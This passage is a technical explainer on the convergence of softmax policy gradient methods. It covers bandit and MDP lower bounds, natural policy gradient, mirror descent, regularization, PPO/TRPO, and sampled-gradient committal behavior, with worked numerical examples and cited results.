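where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards in descending order. Here the threshold is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the ratio starts at 1. It rises throughout, because the best arm's parameter goes up and the worst arm's goes down. With steps of size 2/5, the ratio needs about 12,000 steps to reach 4.5, by which time the best arm's probability has dropped to about 0.00055. The best arm needs about 50,000 steps in total to reach a probability of one half. If the worst arm did not exist and the best arm still started at 0.001, this would take only about 12,700.

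The average reward rises from 0.8992 to just under 0.9 during those first 12,000 steps, so someone who monitored only the reward would not notice that the best arm was becoming less likely. Larger steps can reduce the best arm's probability even further. A single step of size 10,000 would also raise the reward to about 0.9, but it would cut that probability to less than one in a million.

This can happen even when the initial policy does not favor the second-best arm. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 from two initial policies that both chose the worst arm 94% of the time. When the best arm started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first shifted toward the second-best arm and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. A second paper, *Escaping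 the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), proves that some sensitivity to the initial parameters is unavoidable when gradient ascent optimizes an expectation under a softmax, and calls this effect the "softmax gravity well".

### A chain on which the delay compounds

In a bandit, a uniform initial policy avoids the problem. In an MDP it may not, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. An optimal action can have a lower value than its alternatives until the policy has learned to act well in later states, and in the meantime gradient ascent lowers its probability.

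Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, turned this into a lower bound. They constructed MDPs with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1. The initial policy is uniform, training starts equally often in every state, and the gradients are exact. Suppose that γ is above 0.96, η is below (1−γ)²/5 and there are at least c₃/(1−γ)⁶ states. The shortfall, averaged over all states, then takes at least

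(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to fall to 0.07, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants that do not depend on the MDP. For a fixed γ this is a polynomial in the number of states, but its degree grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ).

The slow convergence comes from the factor π(a|s) that the softmax adds to the gradient, not from poor coverage. Uniform starts keep the mismatch coefficient D at or below |S|, so the projected-gradient theorem guarantees convergence on the same MDPs in a polynomial number of steps.

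At the core of the construction is a chain of states numbered up to H, where H is proportional to 1/(1−γ). From state s, for s of 3 or more, the agent has three options:

- It can stop and collect about 0.5.
- It can continue toward state s−1 for no immediate reward. This is the optimal choice, and it eventually pays almost 1 if the agent keeps choosing well.
- It can gamble, which also pays about 0.5 and usually ends the run, but has a small chance of leading toward state s−2.

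Before reaching the next numbered state, the agent has another chance to stop and receive a reward of about 0.5. Only states 1 and 2 directly give a reward close to 1.

Under the uniform policy, an agent that continues will probably stop soon afterwards or choose badly at the end, so continuing is worth less than stopping at once. Gradient ascent therefore makes continuing less likely in state s until the policy in state s−2 is nearly optimal. If this takes T steps, the parameter for continuing will have fallen to about −½ log T by then, ignoring factors that depend on η and γ.

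The gamble benefits first, because its small chance of reaching state s−2 is now worth something. It overtakes stopping, whose parameter falls until it is close to the parameter for continuing. The gradients in a state sum to zero, so parameters that all start at zero always sum to zero. If two of them are near −½ log T, the third must be near log T. The probability of continuing is then about

exp(−½ log T − log T) = T^(−3/2)

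The number of steps an action takes to recover from a low probability is roughly inversely proportional to that probability. So if state s−2 took T steps to learn, state s takes on the order of T^1.5 steps.

Each additional pair of states raises the waiting time to the power 1.5. A first wait of 10⁶ steps would grow to 10⁹, then about 3 × 10¹³, then about 2 × 10²⁰. Li and colleagues make the first wait long by including many copies of states 1 and 2, so that a uniformly random start rarely lands on any given copy and the policy needs about |S|/η steps to learn them. The exponent grows exponentially with the length of the chain, which grows with 1/(1−γ).

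The 1/t theorem still holds on this chain, but training drives c so close to zero that the theorem is little use. The construction is far from a typical problem. Li and colleagues tune the rewards so that each state's options stay nearly balanced at moments when that slows learning. At γ = 0.99, the MDP needs a constant times 10¹² states for a chain of at most 19 numbered states. The bound proves that no polynomial guarantee covers all tabular MDPs for plain softmax policy gradient with such step sizes. It does not establish how often practical problems have this structure.

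### Faster escape from near-deterministic policies

Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a|s), and some forms of regularization keep probabilities away from zero. Other remedies change the softmax itself. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* proposed replacing it with the escort mapping. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the escort mapping avoids the exponential slowdown with exact gradients, but that its guarantees need increasing step sizes and do not extend to sampled gradients.

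Softmax probabilities maximize the average score minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. Labbi and colleagues replace this divergence with others from the same family. With certain Tsallis divergences, an action's probability falls as a power of how far its score lags behind, rather than exponentially as with softmax. They prove that if training also includes a matching penalty and starts in every state with positive probability, the last policy comes close to the unregularized optimum after a polynomial number of samples. Their corresponding bound for softmax with an entropy penalty is exponential.

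Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the softmax but change the update. They multiply each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, −log π(a). Rare actions with negative advantages get weights close to zero. In the limiting version, only actions with positive advantages contribute to the update.

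This addresses the problem in the three-armed example, where the worst arm gave the second-best arm its advantage. The limiting version ignores the worst arm's term, so the best arm gains on the second-best from the first step. The best arm catches up after about 12,500 steps of size 2/5, a quarter of the number the ordinary gradient needs and about the same as if the worst arm did not exist. Mei and Osband also prove that the limiting version converges to the optimum at a 1/t rate in bandits and, when the agent keeps visiting every state, in tabular MDPs with a unique optimal policy.

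Their escape bound is less favorable than it first appears. Suppose that the policy chooses a suboptimal arm j with probability 1−ε, and that the best arm has probability at least ε/K. If the best arm pays Δ more than arm j, the time to catch up with arm j, or else to leave the region that the theorem covers, is at most

(4K/(Δε)) · log(π(j)/π(best))

in the continuous-time version of the method. Mei and Osband emphasize that this is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities. But it also contains 1/ε, which is large whenever the policy is nearly deterministic. The method removes the extra delay that bad arms cause, but a rare best arm still receives a small gradient.

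Mei and Osband trained a small neural-network image classifier to give the same wrong digit for every image, using between 1 and 10,000 training steps. They then trained it for another 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers. With the ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose steadily with the length of the bad pretraining, but with the weighted gradient it stayed flat.

The tabular guarantee does not extend to such networks, because their parameters affect many states at once. Mei and Osband give a counterexample with two equally likely situations in which the policy must take a certain action with the same probability p. The action earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in the other, so p should be zero, and the ordinary policy gradient drives it there. The limiting version of their method settles at p = 1/11, where the expected reward is about −4.1. When the harmful action is rare,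 the method discards the large negative term that would push p to zero.

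## How do natural gradients and regularization change the speed and the destination?

Softmax policy gradient is slow because it scales each update by how often the agent visits a state and how often it takes an action there. The natural policy gradient (NPG) removes both factors. With exact advantages, its iteration bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. Regularization, which adds a penalty to the objective, can also speed up training, but the penalized objective generally has a different optimum from the reward alone.

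### From the Fisher matrix to multiplicative weights

Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move. Under a softmax, the same movement can have very different effects. With two actions, raising one parameter by 1 takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but takes a probability of 0.001 only to 0.0027. NPG, which Kakade introduced in 2001, measures steps by how much the action probabilities change. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse (strictly, the pseudoinverse) of the Fisher information matrix

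F = E[ ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ ]

where the expectation is over states drawn from d^π and actions drawn from π. For a small parameter change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over visited states. The KL divergence between distributions p and q is KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero only when the two are equal.

In a tabular softmax policy, states share no parameters, so F splits into one block per state. Multiplying a state's block by a list of numbers x(a), one per action, gives

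d(s) · π(a|s) · [ x(a) − Σ_b π(b|s) x(b) ]

If x(a) = A(s,a)/(1−γ), the sum over b is zero because advantages average to zero. What remains is d(s)π(a|s)A(s,a)/(1−γ), which is exactly the ordinary gradient. Inverting F therefore turns the ordinary gradient back into A(s,a)/(1−γ). The state distribution cancels because it multiplies both the gradient and the Fisher matrix, and π(a|s) cancels for the same reason. Adding a constant to every action's entry in a state would also solve the equation, but the softmax ignores such constants. With step size η, the update is

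π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp(ηA(s,a)/(1−γ)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. As Agarwal and colleagues note, this is the classical multiplicative weights algorithm, with the current policy's advantages as the payoffs.

In the earlier bandit with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, the best arm started with probability 0.001, and the ordinary gradient took about 50,000 steps of size 2/5 to raise it to one half. Each NPG step of that size multiplies the odds of the best arm against the second-best by exp(0.4 × 0.1), or about 1.04. The best arm's probability rises from the first step and reaches one half after 173 steps. The number of NPG steps grows with the logarithm of 1/π(a) rather than with 1/π(a).

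### A bound without states or actions

The convergence proof by Agarwal and colleagues starts by solving the update for the advantage:

A_t(s,a) = (1−γ)/η · [ log(π_{t+1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) + log Z_t(s) ]

Putting this into the performance difference lemma gives

V⋆(ρ) − V_t(ρ) = (1/η) · E[ KL(π⋆‖π_t) − KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(s) ]

where the expectation is over the states that the optimal policy visits. The difference between the two divergences measures how much closer the step brings the policy to π⋆. To control the remaining term, we apply the lemma to two consecutive policies. From any starting distribution, one NPG step raises the value by at least (1−γ)/η times the average of log Z_t, which is never negative. If we take the optimal policy's visitation distribution d⋆ as the starting distribution, the log Z_t term in the equation above is at most [V_{t+1}(d⋆) − V_t(d⋆)]/(1−γ).

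Now we add up T steps. Both the divergences and the values cancel except at the two ends. From a uniform initial policy, the divergences contribute at most log|A|/η and the values at most 1/(1−γ)². Since the value never falls, the last policy's shortfall is no larger than the average:

V⋆(ρ) − V_T(ρ) ≤ log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T)

If η is at least (1−γ)² log|A|, the first term is no larger than the second, and 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations are enough to come within ε of the optimum. The mismatch coefficient D does not appear in the bound, because the update is the same for every starting distribution. The proof can therefore use d⋆ without requiring samples from it.

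With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the NPG bound is 2,000 iterations. For 100 states, 4 actions and D = 10, the projected-gradient bound is about 2.3 × 10¹⁴. Both numbers are upper bounds, so their ratio does not measure how much faster NPG is on a typical problem. Part of the gap comes from loose analysis. In *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, Xiao improved the projected-gradient bound to the order of |S||A|D²/((1−γ)⁵ε), which is 4 × 10¹⁰ in this example, ignoring a constant factor.

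The NPG bound also assumes exact advantages for every action in every reachable state, including actions the agent has never tried. The ordinary softmax gradient multiplies each action's advantage by π(a|s), so an error in the advantage of a rare action has little effect on the update. The NPG update doesn't have this factor, so the error enters at full size.

The 602-state chain shows how much NPG gains from exact advantages. The ordinary gradient there is at most about 10⁻⁷², yet the NPG bound guarantees coming within 75 of the optimum in about 9,600 steps from a uniform policy. This is possible because the exact advantages already indicate which action leads toward the reward. An agent that has never reached the right end has no data for computing them, and NPG with sampled estimates can even settle permanently on a bad action.

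With a constant step size η, no rate faster than 1/T after T iterations can hold for all MDPs. Cen and Chi derive this from a lower bound that shrinks as exp(−ηΔT), where Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats another in any state under the optimal policy. For any fixed T, there is an MDP with Δ = 1/(ηT), for which this exponential is still 1/e. On any single MDP with positive Δ, convergence eventually becomes exponential.

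### Mirror descent and larger steps

We can also derive the NPG update without the Fisher matrix. In each state, policy mirror descent chooses the new distribution p over actions that maximizes

α · Σₐ p(a)Q^π(s,a) − Div(p, π(·|s))

where α is a step size and Div measures distance from the current policy. With the KL divergence, this gives NPG with α = η/(1−γ). With half the squared Euclidean distance, it gives projected Q-ascent, which adds αQ to the probabilities and projects the result back onto the valid distributions. Lan set out the general method in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Xiao proved that other divergences achieve the same 1/((1−γ)²ε) rate as NPG.

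As α grows, the distance term matters less, and the update approaches policy iteration, which puts all probability on the action with the highest Q-value. Policy iteration converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor each iteration. *On Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (2020) uses this connection to prove linear convergence for several policy-gradient methods when an exact line search chooses the step size.

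Xiao obtains a linear rate with a simpler rule, dividing the step size by γ at every iteration. The number of iterations is then at most

D/(1−γ) · log(2/((1−γ)ε))

or about 530 in the example above. By then the step size has grown by a factor of about 10²⁴, so the late updates are policy iteration in all but name. The mismatch coefficient has returned, but *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) removes it with steps that grow at fixed intervals, and proves a linear rate from every starting state.

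These results concern values, and if several policies are optimal, the value could converge while the policy keeps drifting among them. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) proves that the policies converge to a single optimal policy for a broad family of divergences and any constant step size. The divergence determines how fast they converge. Projected Q-ascent reaches an optimal policy after finitely many steps and stays there, because a projection can set a probability to exactly zero. NPG never sets a probability to zero and approaches its limit exponentially. Certain Tsallis entropies, which replace the logarithm in the usual entropy with a power, give only a polynomial rate near the limit. With the Hellinger mapping, the method reaches its limit in finite time only if every state has more than one optimal action.

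### Penalties that keep actions from disappearing

Regularization is another way to avoid the flat regions near deterministic policies. Agarwal and colleagues studied a log barrier, which adds λ/(|S||A|) times the sum of log π(a|s) over all states and actions to the ordinary softmax objective. The barrier contributes

(λ/|S|) · (1/|A| − π(a|s))

to the gradient for each parameter. This term does not vanish when an action becomes rare. If the total gradient is close enough to zero, every action with a positive advantage must therefore have a probability of at least 1/(2|A|). The reward gradient can no longer hide a large advantage behind a tiny probability, and the shortfall is at most 2λD/(1−γ).

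With λ = ε(1−γ)/(2D), ordinary softmax gradient ascent finds a policy within ε of the optimum after 320|S|²|A|²D²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) iterations. This count is polynomial, unlike the worst case without the barrier, but it is about 5 × 10¹⁷ in the running example. The guarantee applies only to the best policy found during those iterations.

Entropy regularization is more common in practice. It adds β times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), to the reward at every step, which favors policies that spread their probability over several actions. Entropy protects rare actions much less than the log barrier does, because it lies between 0 and log|A| while the barrier's penalty grows without limit. If an arm in a four-armed bandit has probability one in a million, the log barrier pushes its parameter up by almost λ/4, whereas entropy pushes it up by at most about 0.000014β, because the softmax multiplies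 entropy's push by π(a).

Labbi and colleagues write that no polynomial guarantee is known for the ordinary softmax gradient with an entropy penalty. Their own bound is exponential in log(1/p)/(ε(1−γ)³ρ_min), where p is the smallest probability in the reference policy and ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. In the running example with uniform starts and a uniform reference, that exponent is about 1.4 million, ignoring constants, so the bound is not useful there.

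Combining entropy with NPG works much better, because NPG has already removed the factor π(a|s). The update becomes

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1 − ηβ/(1−γ)) · exp(ηQ_β(s,a)/(1−γ))

where Q_β includes the entropy earned in later states. The exponent on the old policy is below 1, so each update shrinks the differences between the old probabilities, and the influence of the initial policy fades geometrically. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, proved that the method needs on the order of

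1/(ηβ) · log(1/ε)

iterations to come within ε of the best regularized value. At the largest step size their theorem allows, η = (1−γ)/β, the old policy drops out of the update entirely and the count becomes 1/(1−γ) · log(1/ε). Very close to the optimum, convergence at this step size is faster still. Lan reached a similar linear rate by a different route, through mirror descent, and Cen and Chi note that neither of the two bounds is always the smaller.

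The table gives the bounds for γ = 0.9, 100 states, 4 actions, D = 10 and a shortfall of at most 0.1 in unregularized value. For the entropy method, we set β = 0.0036 so the penalty accounts for at most half of the shortfall. The policy iteration entry, from Chi and colleagues, is for an error of 0.1 in the Q-values.

| Method, with exact gradients or values | Upper bound on iterations |
|---|---|
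| Softmax gradient with log barrier | 5.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Projected gradient | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| NPG, constant steps | 2,000 |
| Mirror descent, growing steps | 530 |
| NPG with entropy, largest steps | 78 |
| Policy iteration | 44 |

Policy iteration has the smallest bound and uses no gradients. When the exact Q-values are available, an algorithm has little need for small steps, so the case for gradient methods depends on how well they work with approximate values and with policies too large to store in a table.

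A recent result weakens the need for exact values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*, keep a running table of Q-value estimates and improve it only once between policy updates, using the observed reward and the current estimate for the next state. Earlier proofs for regularized mirror descent generally required an accurate evaluation of each new policy. Chen and colleagues still obtain a linear rate when each of these single updates is exact. When the data come from one long run of a separate behavior policy, the method needs on the order of

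1/((1−γ)⁵σε)

observed transitions, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the smallest long-run frequency of any state–action pair in the data. If the behavior policy never tries some action, σ is zero and there is no guarantee. The requirement to know about untried actions has become a requirement to try them.

The polynomial bound of Labbi and colleagues for their Tsallis method does not require NPG, but even with the best Tsallis parameter, the number of samples grows as ε⁻¹², so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 4,000. They also put the Tsallis softmax and penalty into PPO. On a pole-balancing task, Tsallis parameters below 1 outperformed standard PPO, and the gap widened as the rewards became noisier. A parameter of 0.7 worked best on the largest versions of a grid task with a single rewarding path, but no single value was best on every task.

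### Where a penalized policy ends up

The penalty also changes which policy is optimal. Suppose we train a bandit policy to maximize expected reward minus β times its divergence from a fixed reference policy π_ref:

Σₐ π(a)r(a) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Let π_β(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for r(a) and substituting turns the objective into

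β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_β, so the optimum is π_β. This policy keeps some probability on every action that the reference policy might take, however bad the action is. Entropy regularization is the special case where the reference policy is uniform. In an MDP, the regularized Q-values replace the rewards.

The two arms from the earlier example have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.3. The table shows the optimum for different penalty weights when the reference policy picks the better arm 1% of the time.

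| β | Probability of the better arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.313 |
| 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.355 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.798 |

At β = 0.1, a perfectly trained policy still picks the worse arm 40% of the time. Always picking the better arm would earn 0.8, but the penalty would be 0.1 × log 100 ≈ 0.46, for a total of 0.34. The trained policy earns only 0.6, but its penalty is about 0.21, for a total of 0.39. More training cannot raise the expected reward, because the policy already maximizes its training objective.

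The same comparison bounds the loss in general. The regularized optimum must score at least as well on the regularized objective as always choosing the best arm a⋆, so it loses at most β log(1/π_ref(a⋆)) in expected reward. In an MDP with a uniform reference over |A| actions, the bound is β log|A|/(1−γ). Shrinking β can therefore make the loss as small as we like.

Shrinking β weakens the convergence guarantee by an amount that depends on the algorithm. For entropy-regularized NPG with a fixed step size, halving β doubles the leading term of the iteration bound. Larger steps can offset this, but they make the policy more sensitive to errors. At the largest step size, the new policy is proportional to exp(Q_β/β). With β = 0.0036, an error of 0.1 in one Q-value changes the odds between two actions by a factor of about 10¹². For the ordinary softmax gradient, Labbi and colleagues' bound grows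 exponentially as β shrinks.

In a bandit, a single NPG step of size η = 1/β from π_ref lands exactly on π_β. The next NPG step starts from the new policy, whereas the regularized objective still uses π_ref as its reference. In the example, a step of size 10 raises the better arm's probability from 1% to 60%, and a second raises it to 99.5%, while the regularized optimum stays at 60%. Resetting the reference to the latest policy, as some language-model training does, therefore lets the policy keep moving toward higher reward.

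Another option is to reduce the penalty gradually. Li and Wei describe an earlier method, homotopic policy mirror descent, that does this with adaptive steps and converges linearly to the unregularized optimum. When several policies are optimal, it converges to the one with the highest entropy, so the penalty affects which optimal policy the method reaches even as its weight goes to zero.

### How closely TRPO and PPO follow NPG

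Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, improves an estimate of the new policy's reward while limiting its average KL divergence from the old policy. Cen and colleagues write that, in the tabular setting, TRPO can be viewed as the entropy-regularized NPG update with a line search. They also cite a proof by Shani and colleagues that TRPO gets within ε of the optimum of an entropy-regularized MDP in O(1/ε) iterations.

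The resemblance is looser with a neural network. The state distribution canceled because each state had its own parameters. When states share parameters, improving the policy in one state can make it worse in another, and the Fisher matrix weights this tradeoff by how often the agent visits each state. The matrix also has a row and a column for every parameter, and Labbi and colleagues note that this kind of rescaling becomes less practical as problems grow.

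PPO does not use the Fisher matrix. Its first step on each new batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step that still contains the factor π(a|s), so it can lower the probability of the best arm, as in the three-armed example.

Further passes over the same batch can bring PPO closer to a multiplicative update. But clipping at 0.2 sets the same limit of 1.2 times the old probability whether an action's advantage is slight or large, whereas NPG's factor grows exponentially with the advantage. Clipping also differs from a penalty toward a fixed reference policy, because it restrains each update relative to a policy that changes with every batch and adds no term that favors the original policy.

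PPO also has to estimate advantages from samples. An arm with probability 0.001 is missing from about 61% of batches of 500 draws, and those batches contain no direct evidence of its reward.

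## What changes when the gradient is estimated from the agent's own actions?

An agent that learns from its own actions also chooses its own training data. If an unlucky update makes a good action rare, the agent has fewer chances to correct the mistake, and if it stops taking the action, it learns nothing more about it. An exact gradient would keep raising the action's parameter even if the agent never took it, because the gradient is computed from the action's true advantage.

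Estimating the gradient from the agent's own actions changes which methods are reliable. Natural policy gradient (NPG) can settle permanently on a bad action, while softmax policy gradient is slower but eventually finds the best one. Most of the precise results are for bandits.

### How sampled NPG gets stuck

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) studies a bandit with two arms that always pay 1 and 0. Let θ be the log-odds of drawing the better arm, so the agent draws it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Exact NPG with step size α adds α to θ at every step. The sampled version draws one arm, subtracts a baseline b from its reward and divides by the probability of that arm. Drawing the better arm therefore adds α(1−b)/p to θ, and drawing the worse arm adds αb/(1−p). The average change is α for any b, as in exact NPG.

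Suppose that b = −1, which has the same effect as raising the payoffs to 2 and 1 and using no baseline. Let α = 1 and start at θ = 0. With probability one half, the agent draws the worse arm first. This lowers θ to −2 and p to 0.119. A second draw of the worse arm lowers p to 0.042, and a third lowers it to 0.015. The probability that the agent draws the worse arm forever is

0.5 × 0.881 × 0.958 × 0.985 × … ≈ 0.41

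The product stays above zero because p shrinks exponentially, which makes the factors approach 1 quickly enough. In about 41% of runs, the agent never tries the better arm. Chung and colleagues prove that this probability is positive for every negative constant baseline and every constant step size. In their 200-step simulations, the share of runs that converged to the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% across three increasing step sizes.

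The average of θ across runs does not reveal these failures, because rare but very large corrections keep it rising by exactly 1 per step. At θ = −10, the agent draws the better arm about once in 22,000 steps, and a single such draw would raise θ by about 44,000. In the runs that fail, that draw never happens.

### Baselines do more than reduce noise

People usually subtract a baseline to reduce variance. In this bandit, the baseline that minimizes variance is 1−p, which makes both possible updates equal to +α. Baselines ε above and ε below this value both give a variance of ε²/(p(1−p)), so variance cannot explain any difference between their outcomes.

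Chung and colleagues prove that the agent's convergence depends on ε. If ε is below −1, the agent can converge to the worse arm. If ε is between −1 and 1, it converges to the better arm in probability, meaning that the chance of being more than any given distance from the optimum tends to zero. If ε is 1 or more, they prove only that θ eventually passes any given threshold, and θ may fall back afterwards.

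When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline puts most rewards below it and pushes the agent toward other actions, which slows convergence but makes it harder to get stuck.

With three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, NPG can fail to reach the best arm even with the minimum-variance baseline. That baseline can drop below 0.7, and drawing the second-best arm then makes that arm more likely. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, every step raises the best arm's probability relative to the others, and NPG converges to the best arm with probability 1 despite the higher variance. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two highest rewards are. The policy's current value is a more practical baseline, and it also led to the best arm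 in the plotted runs, though slowly.

Another remedy is to draw actions from a separate policy that keeps exploring, and to correct for the difference by dividing each reward by that policy's probability of choosing the action. If the separate policy gives every action a probability of at least εₜ at step t, and tεₜ² goes to infinity, sampled NPG converges to the optimum in probability with any bounded baseline. In a small bandit, choosing an action uniformly at random 1% of the time would be enough, but this is much less practical when there are too many actions to try them all.

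### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn the idea of commitment into a general test. Suppose that the agent draws the same action a at every step, and let πₜ(a) be the probability that the algorithm gives it after t steps. The committal rate of the algorithm on that action is

κ(a) = sup{ α ≥ 0 : t^α · [1 − πₜ(a)] stays bounded as t → ∞ }

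κ(a) measures how fast the probability of choosing any action other than a goes to zero, as a power of 1/t. Mei and colleagues prove that, when rewards are positive and noiseless, an algorithm can converge to the optimum with probability 1 only if κ(a) ≤ 1 for every suboptimal action a.

The threshold is 1 because of how infinite products behave. If the chance of trying another action at step t is 1/(t+1), the chance of repeating the same action for T steps is 1/(T+1). This tends to zero as T grows, so the agent will eventually try another action. If the chance of trying another action is instead 1/(t+1)², the probability of repeating the same action forever is one half.

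With the softmax policy gradient, each draw of action a raises its parameter by η(1−π(a))r(a). The updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so with repeated draws 1−π(a) falls only as 1/t, and κ = 1. These small updates near deterministic policies slow learning when the gradient is exact, but when it is sampled they also keep the policy from ruling out other actions too soon. NPG without a baseline raises the parameter by at least ηr(a) on every draw, so 1−π(a) falls exponentially and κ is infinite.

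Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off between speed and certainty. To converge faster than 1/t, an algorithm must commit to the best action at a rate above 1. If it commits equally fast to some suboptimal action, it can get stuck there. The theorem applies to algorithms in which drawing the best action every time raises its probability at least as much as any other sequence of draws. A baseline between the two highest rewards avoids the trade-off because only the best action's reward exceeds it.

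A committal rate of at most 1 does not guarantee success, because an algorithm that never updates its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

Training several independent copies of an agent and keeping the best also makes failure less likely. If each copy fails 40% of the time, ten copies all fail about once in 10,000 attempts. Mei and colleagues describe TRPO and PPO as based on NPG, and suggest that the risk of a run failing explains why practitioners need several random seeds for them. The explanation is less certain for PPO, which follows NPG only loosely.

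### Why the noise fades by itself

The positive results concern the stochastic gradient bandit algorithm, which is REINFORCE with a tabular softmax policy and one draw per update. For rewards between −R and R, the standard analysis shows that one step raises the expected value by at least

η‖∇V‖² − (5/2)R²η²

The second term accounts for noise. The gradient tends to zero near any deterministic policy, but this term does not. Earlier proofs therefore used shrinking step sizes, penalties or other noise controls, which usually slowed convergence.

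In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) show that the noise term overestimates the noise. When one arm has most of the probability, the agent usually draws that arm, and the resulting update is small because it contains the factor 1−π(a). Draws of other arms cause larger updates but are rare. In the earlier bandit with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.3, the average squared length of the gradient estimate falls from 0.18 when the arms are equally likely to 0.002 when the better arm has probability 0.99.

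More generally, the average squared length is at most a constant times ‖∇V‖, and the curvature of the objective is at most 3‖∇V‖. The expected loss from noise is proportional to the product of these two quantities and η². It therefore shrinks as ‖∇V‖², in step with the expected progress, and a small constant step size improves the policy on average at every step. The step size in the proof is

η = Δ²/(40K^(3/2)R³)

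where K is the number of arms and Δ is the smallest difference between any two arms' mean rewards.

The noise also fades near bad deterministic policies, so the proof needs another argument to rule them out. Suppose the policy converges to a suboptimal arm. The parameters of better arms then rise on average. Mei and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, these parameters are bounded below and the suboptimal arm's parameter is bounded above. The suboptimal arm's probability therefore cannot approach 1, which contradicts the assumption that the policy converges to that arm.

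They also give a 1/t rate for the expected shortfall, but, as in the exact case, its constant depends on the best arm's lowest probability during training. In one of their examples, the agent makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's initial probability.

Baselines matter less here than for NPG. A baseline that narrows the range of rewards improves the constants, but the algorithm converges without one. In simulations with ten arms and a poor initial policy, subtracting the average past reward even slowed learning.

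### Any constant step size, eventually

The step size in that theorem can be tiny. For four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, it is about 0.00007. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper posted online in 2025, proves that the algorithm converges to the best arm with probability 1 for any constant step size, provided that rewards are bounded and no two arms have the same mean.

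The proof counts how often the agent draws each arm:

1. If the agent draws an arm only finitely many times, that arm's probabilities over all steps have a finite sum, and its parameter stays bounded.
2. Suppose that the agent draws only one arm infinitely often. The other arms' parameters then stay bounded. The remaining arm's parameter also stays bounded, because its updates contain the factor 1−π(a), which is the total probability of the others. But if every parameter is bounded, every arm keeps at least some fixed probability, and the agent draws all of them infinitely often. This contradiction means that the agent draws at least two arms infinitely often.
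3. Suppose that the best arm is not among them. The worst arm that the agent keeps drawing eventually pays less than the policy's average, so its parameter has an upper bound. The best arm's parameter has a lower bound by step 1. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore bounded, which is impossible if the agent draws one of them infinitely often and the other only finitely often.

Once the best arm is sure to keep appearing, the argument eliminates the other arms one at a time, starting from the worst.

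This guarantee doesn't limit how long convergence can take. In simulations of the four-armed bandit, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. At a step size of 100, one run in ten was still stuck after a million steps, and at 1,000, three in ten were.

A single update can cause this. Suppose the policy starts uniform, the step size is 1,000 and the first draw is the second-best arm, with a reward of 0.05. That arm's parameter rises by 37.5 and the others fall by 12.5, which leaves each of the others with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². The chance that the agent tries any of them in the next million steps is less than one in a quadrillion. The theorem still guarantees that the agent will eventually find the best arm.

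### What step size limits the total loss?

Regret is the total expected reward that the agent loses over a finite run compared with always choosing the best arm. Good bandit algorithms have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round does not shrink. Denisov and Walton (2020) gave an early regret bound, polynomial in log T, for a related method that adjusts the arm probabilities directly (*Regret Analysis of a Markov Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-arm Bandits*).

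Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, locate the step-size threshold for two arms with rewards between −1 and 1 and a uniform initial policy. If the arms' means differ by a small gap Δ, regret is logarithmic in the number of rounds T when the step size η is slightly below Δ. For larger η, regret on some bandits grows roughly as T^(1−Δ/η) or faster, where T^(1−Δ/η) equals √T at η = 2Δ.

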